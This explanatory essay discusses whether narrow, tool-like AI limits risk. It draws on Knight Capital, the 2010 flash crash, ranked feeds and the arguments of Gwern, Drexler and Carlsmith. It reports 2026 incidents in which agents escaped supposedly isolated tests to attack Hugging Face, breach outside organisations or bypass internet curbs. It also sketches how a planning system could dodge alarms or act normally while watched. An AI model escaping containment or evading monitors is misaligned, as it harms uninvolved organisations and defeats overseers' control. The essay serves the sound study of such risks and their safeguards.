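Biological design tools are specialised AI systems that generate designs for new genetic sequences or proteins, much as a language model generates text. They can help develop medicines, but someone could also use them to look for more dangerous versions of known pathogens. An expert with a laboratory would be much better able to use such a design than the novices in the trial.

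In 2025 a team at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to show how such sequences could evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The researchers made none of them, partly because others might have seen this as an attempt to develop a bioweapon. The work exposed a weakness in screening, but nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked. According to Hindustan Times, a study funded by America's Department of War concluded that design tools could one day help make pathogens more virulent or harder to treat.

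Researchers have tested harmless designs in the laboratory. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped compose complete working genomes for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria, and killed *E. coli*.

The originality of these viruses is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the system to a language model trained on many copies of a famous poem and then asked for a poem with the same first line. If the comparison is fair, the result is better evidence that AI can produce working variations on a known virus than that it can invent a new kind. Variations on a dangerous virus could still be dangerous. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's statement that AI "can already design novel biological threats" goes further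 than these experiments, which didn't involve a virus that infects people.

General-purpose models may also help experts. Hindustan Times reports that people with doctorates wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, and wrote them much faster, with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone. Every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. An expert is more likely to notice such an error than someone who needs the model's help. Torres, one of the researchers behind the novice trial, says there is still little good data on whether AI helps laboratory experts or skilled AI users more.

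Automation could reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired some faults. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. A user of such a laboratory might need less skill but would depend more on its owners, who can refuse a request. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also refuse an order if they recognise the danger.

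### People with tools against AIs with plans

Narrow systems could also help people resist an AI that seeks power. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the relevant contest is between an AI that plans over years and people who have powerful AI tools with short-term goals, not between that AI and unaided people.

Barak and Edelman define a short-term goal as producing something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge. A company's strategy for the next decade doesn't qualify, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect both firms to benefit greatly from AI engineers, but the second to gain much less from its AI chief executive.

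Their main reason is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict, so extra intelligence helps less with long-term plans. They also note that short-term work is easier to grade and therefore suits current training methods. People could often check a tool's work, as they do with proofs, instead of trusting the tool. For example, AI could help them write software and prove that it resists certain attacks, which would protect them from human hackers too.

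As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above but earned only a third as much. They argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the very top of the range. But differences among people, including the presidents Patel discusses, are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

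Chess gives Barak and Edelman's critics a better argument because, as the two acknowledge in a footnote, the human partner in a chess team is presumably no longer needed. They reply that business and politics are much less predictable than chess. This unpredictability may limit an AI's advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a human leader would add anything.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a significant advantage, while they would have to show that none exists. They claim only that current evidence doesn't support such an advantage. Another reader disputes their division of jobs, because scientists often pursue long-term programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. People who used only short-term AI might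 therefore lose some of AI's value for research.

Barak and Edelman drew much of their evidence from systems like GPT-3. AI agents have since learned to complete research tasks that last for hours, but they are still far from carrying out a plan over several years, so Barak and Edelman's central claim remains untested.

As Barak and Edelman acknowledge, a long-term AI could also use short-term tools, so the tools alone don't give people an advantage. People's advantage is that they already own the firms, laboratories and power stations, but they don't all act together. A company that lets an AI make its decisions without review may act faster than a rival whose managers check each one, and the rival may then feel pressure to stop checking.

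## How much can a simple system with wide access do?

Trading programs are much less intelligent than a superhuman theorem prover, but they can commit their owners' money. Stockbrokers stopped reviewing each of the programs' decisions long ago, because a person can't keep up with thousands of orders a second. The algorithms that rank social media posts also have a narrow skill and very wide access, in their case to the attention of millions of people.

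### An order router that lost count

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router filled each customer's order (the parent order) by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. On 1 August 2012, part of the router stopped counting the shares it had bought or sold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

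The fault came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that counted completed shares, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. To mark the orders that needed this code, it reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was meant to replace the old, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

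When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the count that would have stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 trades a second.

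Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

### The limits that were missing

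The router had permission to spend Knight's money. The firm had several safeguards, but none could automatically stop the router when the total became absurdly large.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Automatic error messages | Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them |
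| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | The cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where unmatched trades collected | Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order |
| A risk monitor | It showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy |

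Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have ended the episode in about a second if it had blocked further orders. But the limit did not block them, just as Operator's training to ask before buying did not force it to ask.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required better controls than Knight had. Under the rule, brokers must have controls that block orders above a preset financial limit and catch duplicate orders. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

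### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses began with a mistake in one firm's software, whereas the damage in the earlier crash of 6 May 2010 came from how the main programs reacted to one another, even though each did what its users had set it to do. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures contracts, investigated the crash together, and their staff published the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

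Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that tried to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the regulators' summary and quotes a New York Times article that names the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to the article, Barclays supplied the program but the seller chose its settings.

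The company sold the contracts in 20 minutes. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much at once. They soon began to resell what they had bought, which raised trading volume. The fund's program responded by selling faster, although part of the new volume came from contracts it had already sold.

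Such a loop can sustain itself if contracts are resold often enough. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands twelve times within a minute, counting the first sale. That adds twelve contracts to the volume, and 9 per cent of twelve is 1.08, so each sale leads to slightly more than one further sale. The real figures varied from minute to minute, but in one 14-second period high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

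The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Some buyers came back, and prices soon began to recover. Because the fund's program took no account of price, it kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically when prices fell suddenly, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that traders post only because the rules require them to quote some price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

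Observers disagree about how much of this one program caused. CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, said its markets had functioned properly. By its count, traders exchanged 5.7 million of these contracts that day, so the fund's sale was about 1.3 per cent of the total. But most of that volume came from traders passing contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole imbalance. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, still concluded that there was "no one culprit", because the market had been running short of buyers before the sale began.

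Regulators and exchanges responded with automatic pauses for individual stocks. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, which stopped trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these pauses with limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price. Such rules protect other investors from extreme prices but do little for a firm like Knight, which can lose large sums through millions of trades at only slightly bad prices. The market access rule is meant to catch that kind of error before the orders leave the broker.

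### Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Social media feeds usually start with the posts that an algorithm predicts people will click, like, share or watch. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that replacing this ranking with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Three newer experiments did find effects on some of the outcomes they measured.

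In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one during the summer of 2023. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking itself without the platform's cooperation. Their participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same technique on three platforms to test five alternative algorithms, most of them designed to reduce hostility between supporters of different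 parties.

| Experiment | Participants and length | Main effect on attitudes | No detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users of X, about seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction | Party identification and hostility between parties; any political attitude when users switched the algorithm off |
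| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users of X, ten days, the last seven with altered feeds | With fewer hostile posts, feelings towards the other party were 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale; with more, 2.5 points colder | Emotions reported after the experiment; time spent on X |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations | Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side, support for political violence |

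These are small changes for any one person. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th, and a shift of 0.03 only to the 51st. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found effects on three, so chance may partly explain a result this small. They expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm, because their extension didn't work on phones and couldn't change what people chose to post, but nobody has tested this.

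But a feed can reach many people at once. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, some users who had a chronological feed were assigned to keep it and others to switch to an algorithmic one. Of those who kept it, 19.6 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25.2 per cent of those assigned to switch. If the same held for a million similar users, the algorithm would have changed the answers of about 55,000. A persuasive chatbot has a much larger effect on each person, but it needs 15 minutes of their attention for a single topic.

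Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they keep seeing these accounts in a chronological feed. This could also explain the null results from 2020, since those participants had used the algorithm before the experiment. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

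### Large effects without power

None of these systems had the goal of causing the changes described here. Knight's router did not represent falling share prices or a firm's losses. Feed algorithms are a harder case because they select for something. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as posts in its chronological feed, so the algorithm was good at finding popular posts. Its political influence could still be a side effect. A controlled experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalised ranking combined with a reward for engagement was enough to make audiences more polarised.

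One way to tell whether a system aims at an effect is to block the effect and see whether the system finds another way to achieve it. The fund's program carried on the same way whether prices were falling or rising. Nothing in Piccardi and colleagues' results suggests that X's algorithm worked around the extension that reordered its posts. Knight's staff struggled to stop the router because they misunderstood the fault and the firm had no procedures for halting a malfunctioning router, but the router did nothing to keep itself running. These systems had effects, but they lacked power because they could not overcome resistance.

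The owners of simple systems don't always gain power either. Knight's router only cost its owner money. A feed's owner is in a much better position. Piccardi and colleagues showed that someone who controls the ranking can choose to make people feel warmer or colder towards their opponents. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers needed each person's consent and a browser extension, but a platform can change the ranking for everyone.

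That doesn't establish that X's owner, Elon Musk, chose the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. An unintended tilt becomes a form of power only once the owner knows about it and can decide whether to keep it.

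### Access without a plan

The trading cases show that a system with enough access can do enormous damage with very little intelligence, but they don't show how much access matters relative to intelligence. Nobody varied the intelligence of Knight's router while keeping its connections the same. We also hear about these two programs because they went wrong, while thousands of others trade every day without incident.

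They are also cases of loss and disorder, which are easy to cause by accident. Almost any program that trades at random with billions of dollars will lose money. To *make* $460 million in 45 minutes, a program would have to predict prices or influence them deliberately, which takes great skill. Access alone can therefore be enough to cause a disaster, but a system also needs some intelligence to steer events towards a particular outcome.

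A system that could plan would also be harder to stop than Knight's router. With the same access, it might keep each trade small enough to avoid triggering a pause, or behave normally whenever staff were investigating. Alarms triggered by wild prices or floods of duplicate orders work well against errors, which don't adapt to avoid detection. A financial limit that blocks orders is more robust because it caps the total whatever the reason for the trades. But a planning system might look for a way to raise the limit or trade through another firm, so its operators would have to protect the limit as well as the account.

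## Do limits on scope and access last?

Stockbrokers stopped reviewing each order because the reviews slowed them down, and owners of other AI systems may drop limits for similar reasons. A company can replace a specialised system with a more general one, or connect an isolated system to its network, whenever the extra usefulness seems worth the risk. A skilled system might also get past a limit that its owner meant to keep.

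### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could be a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave out the action and still have an extremely useful system. But an owner can also add the ability to act later.

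Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that owners will keep loosening these limits. The first reason is economic. As programs get faster, human checks take up a larger share of the total time, so dropping them saves proportionally more. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the total time. If a new program drafts the contract in five minutes, dropping the check would save two-thirds.

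Under Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share *h* of a process's total time, better software can't make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. If a trader accounts for half the time each decision takes, for example, better software can never double the firm's speed, but a rival without such a trader doesn't have this limit.

People may also get worse at checking, because they lose practice and come to trust the software. Gwern gives the example of American military drones. The Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to supervise them, and Gwern sees signs that the supervisors were starting to approve decisions without really checking them. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but Gwern thinks "the pressure will always be there".

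Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that the need to react quickly in markets and on battlefields can lead people to hand tactical decisions to AI. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategy, where the stakes are higher, a few days' delay rarely matters and people can evaluate advice before they follow it. A firm choosing where to build a factory, for example, gains almost nothing by deciding in a second. But after years of good advice, the firm might trust the AI enough to stop checking, even when it has time to check.

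### Does intelligence itself require action?

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better when acting would help it learn. Similarly, medical researchers who analyse trial results as they arrive can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

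But most of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A neural network may choose which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to work on a question or which examples to learn from. The computer in the sealed chamber on the Moon could do all of this. It would need outside access only for a few others, such as searching the internet or running experiments. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to let systems control their own thinking, but a weaker one to connect them to the world. Language models also learn a great deal by predicting text people have already written, which involves no outside action.

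*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could lose its limits. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, such as energy, money and influence. The tool is also one of those resources, and may be the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* presents this as a fairly weak argument. The owner can reject the plan, and a theorem prover couldn't propose it, because it has no concept of itself as a resource. But a general-purpose model does have that concept, and an owner who asked for the best plan is likely to take the proposal seriously.

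### One phone or several gadgets?

Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting AI systems to stay specialised. Developers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its one job, just as companies divide work among people with different training. A smartphone's camera and torch, for example, are worse than the best separate ones. But several systems can cost more to build and store than one, and somebody has to coordinate them. Most people carry the smartphone despite its weaker parts, and a single personal assistant is similarly more convenient than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel.

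General systems also cope better with change. A factory that redesigns its product may have to replace its specialised robots, while flexible ones could learn the new task. And for some jobs, developers can't find enough examples to train a specialised system. Few people have designed a railway system, so the practical way to automate that job may be to train an AI on many other things first.

Carlsmith is cautious about how far to take this, because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need from the abilities a person uses for the same task. Farmers have many skills, but farms have automated much of their work without building a robot with all of those skills. Similarly, someone might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of what is going on around it, but the cars of 2021 managed without much of one.

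Drexler goes further and argues that a single, all-purpose agent would offer little that a large collection of *services* couldn't. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. The collection could be completely general, because one of its services would develop new ones. If a customer needed something that no existing service could do, the development service would build one that could. People would get the benefits of general intelligence without putting all of it into one machine with its own long-term goals.

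Unlike AlphaGo, which knows only Go, the services Drexler proposes can have broad knowledge. A superb translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and engineering. Drexler thinks it would still be safe because developers optimise it only to translate quickly and accurately. Each translation is a separate episode, so the system gains nothing from plans that extend beyond it. This is a weaker protection than ignorance, because experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that narrow training doesn't always keep a model's behaviour narrow.

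### When several services form one agent

A collection of bounded services can also pursue a long-term goal that none of them has individually. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, and another predicts how each would affect the company's earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Together, these systems pursue higher earnings within the law.

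In this example, the company built the combination on purpose. Drexler acknowledges that connected services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says researchers need to study how to avoid it. He also accepts that people could deliberately use the services to build dangerous agents, including ones that try to make as much money as possible.

Drexler's design still has an advantage over a single agent, because people can intervene at the boundaries between its parts. The company could have a lawyer do the third system's job and block any plan the lawyer rejects. It could also have rival systems check one another's work. But Amdahl's law applies to the lawyer too. As the other systems get faster, the legal check will take up a larger share of the total time, and the company will have a growing incentive to automate it. Once it does, the combination will run without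 human involvement.

### What companies were building in 2026

When Drexler wrote, companies mostly sold separate systems for translation, speech and image recognition. By 2026, the leading AI companies' main products were general-purpose models, and such models had also produced the year's famous mathematical results. Even some specialised products were versions of general ones. In September, for example, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and a variant called Flash Cyber, iClarified reported in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

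This is compatible with Drexler's account, which defines a service by what it does and leaves open how developers build it. Many customers use a general-purpose model for one bounded job, such as answering questions about deliveries. But the limits on that job now come mostly from instructions, access and permissions, which the operator could change within a day. Specialised programs still do well where speed or cost matters most, as in trading, and where the data are unlike ordinary text, as in predicting the shapes of proteins.

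Companies were also giving more work to agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Smaller firms were further behind. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the share of American firms using any AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

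These figures fit Gwern's prediction about the direction of change, but they count firms, not the access that each firm grants. A company that runs a thousand agents may only let them read documents. The slow growth among ordinary firms also suggests that there are many obstacles to automation, despite the pressure to automate. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Both reasons are plausible, but restraint can also make business sense.

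Carlsmith notes that two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. An AI company that expects a comparable disaster has good reason to hold back a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of an agentic model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This incentive works only if the company notices the problem in time, so Carlsmith worries most about systems that behave well enough to be attractive but fail later.

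### The contractor and the bank account

So far the owner has been the one to remove the limit. To explain how a system might get past a limit its owner wants to keep, Carlsmith compares the system to a contractor called Bob. Bob would like to have his employer's money, and the employer wants to keep it. They can still work together safely because the employer pays Bob for his work without giving him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing.

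Carlsmith calls the first precaution controlling Bob's *options* and the second controlling his *incentives*. Both can fail if Bob is skilled enough. If he is a good enough hacker, he can get into the account without being given access, and the employer may not find out. The law also stops deterring him if he is good enough at avoiding detection.

Suppose Bob would gain £10,000 from a theft if he got away with it, and lose £90,000 in fines and future work if the police caught him. With a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, he would lose £40,000 on average. With a 5 per cent chance, he would gain £5,000 on average. If Bob cares only about money, he can turn from an honest contractor into a thief once the chance of getting caught falls below 10 per cent, even if the law and what he wants stay the same.

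The same holds for access in general. Locking something away from Bob works only if he isn't skilled enough to open the lock. A chess program has no such skill, so almost any lock will hold it. The next version of a general-purpose model may have the skill, so a network boundary that held the old version may not hold the new one. Carlsmith concludes that security and monitoring have to improve as fast as the systems they restrict. He adds that people can use other AI systems to help with this, including specialised ones that pose little risk.

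### Test environments that were not closed

In 2026 AI companies found that some of their limits on their own systems had failed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach, and OpenAI stopped the training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent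 bypasses internet curbs*.

The consequences extended beyond the companies' test systems to Hugging Face and the three organisations, none of which had agreed to take part. Carlsmith had called this possibility *unintentional deployment*, in which a system gains real-world influence before anyone has decided to release it. The companies responded by tightening the limits. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July attack, and Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

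All of these systems were general-purpose models in restricted settings, so the incidents are evidence about isolation but not about whether a specialised system would stay specialised.

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases also involve different kinds of failure. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so the models had access the testers thought they had withheld. This is like leaving the bank password on Bob's desk, and a better checklist might prevent it. OpenAI's July agents are more like Carlsmith's skilled hacker.

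The incidents also don't establish that the models wanted freedom or power. The July and April cases arose in hacking tests, where the models' task was to attack something. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. They pursued this narrow aim on another company's computers, much as Minsky's imaginary agent looks beyond mathematics for the means to finish a proof. The cases don't give a failure rate either, because that would require a count of the tests in which the models stayed contained.

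Even a perfect enclosure restricts only the system inside it. In a chapter titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", Drexler argues that once developers know how to build a kind of system, they can train and run many versions for different purposes. If one laboratory keeps its best model offline, another may sell a similar one with internet access.

### Granting only what the task needs

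Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend the *principle of least privilege*, a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. In their version, the operator first asks whether the task requires a particular form of access. If it does, the operator works out everything the access would make possible, including harmful uses, and restricts it as far as the task allows. Finally, the operator plans for the possibility that a future system will manipulate people into granting it more access. This advice doesn't rely on knowing how skilled or well-intentioned a system is.

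For example, an AI system that books business trips has to read its user's calendar, but it doesn't need to delete appointments or read old emails. It also needs a way to pay, such as a card limited to travel purchases up to a fixed amount.

The third step is the hardest to carry out, because the user usually has the authority to widen the system's access. The claim in a request such as "I could finish this much faster if you let me use your main account" may be true. The experiments in which AI models out-argued elite debaters give some reason to have someone who hasn't been talking to the system decide on such requests.

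Least privilege can also weaken human oversight, because a system with few permissions has to ask for approval often, and a person who approves a hundred requests a day may stop reading them. Stix and colleagues therefore want operators to weigh the risks of broader permissions against those of less human oversight. They advise the most care in high-stakes settings, which they say include AI research, the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

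In its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the UK government tells developers and operators whose AI systems interact with other systems or data to grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI system needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission.

### Access in the European Code of Practice

The European Union addresses access through the companies that build the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help these companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*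 (2025). It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

The code's safety chapter requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must consider a model's affordances, such as its access to tools, as a source of risk along with its capabilities and tendencies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also lists affordances among the things companies must examine. Companies must reduce any unacceptable risk and then assess it again.

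So to meet the code's terms, a company has to consider what its model could do with a web browser or the ability to run programs, as well as what it can do alone. But the safety chapter applies to only a small number of model developers, and it is usually the customer who decides to connect a model to a hospital's records or a payment system. A developer can anticipate common arrangements and restrict some of them, but it can't examine every customer's network. The code is also limited to general-purpose models, so it would normally leave out a specialised trading program or protein-design tool, however much access its owner gave it.

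### A "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems' access to keep growing despite such measures. They argue that capabilities will continue to improve, and that economic and strategic competition will push companies and governments to use the systems for more important work with broader permissions. Society would then probably reach what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which some AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, access, permissions and skill to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

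The trigger could be a system with bad aims or an ordinary malfunction. Knight lost $460 million because of a malfunctioning router that had no aims. Stix and colleagues therefore think that giving AI systems good aims would not remove the danger, and they consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. They propose keeping the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", so that the trigger never comes or people contain its effects. This would require strict testing before deployment, constant monitoring by people and other AI systems, policies on acceptable uses, and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

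This forecast of an eventual serious loss of control depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a century would be about 63 per cent, and over a long enough time it would approach certainty. But if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of it ever happening would stay below 2 per cent. The forecast is therefore right only if safeguards fail to improve fast enough to offset the growth in skill and access. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the yearly risk or how quickly it might change.
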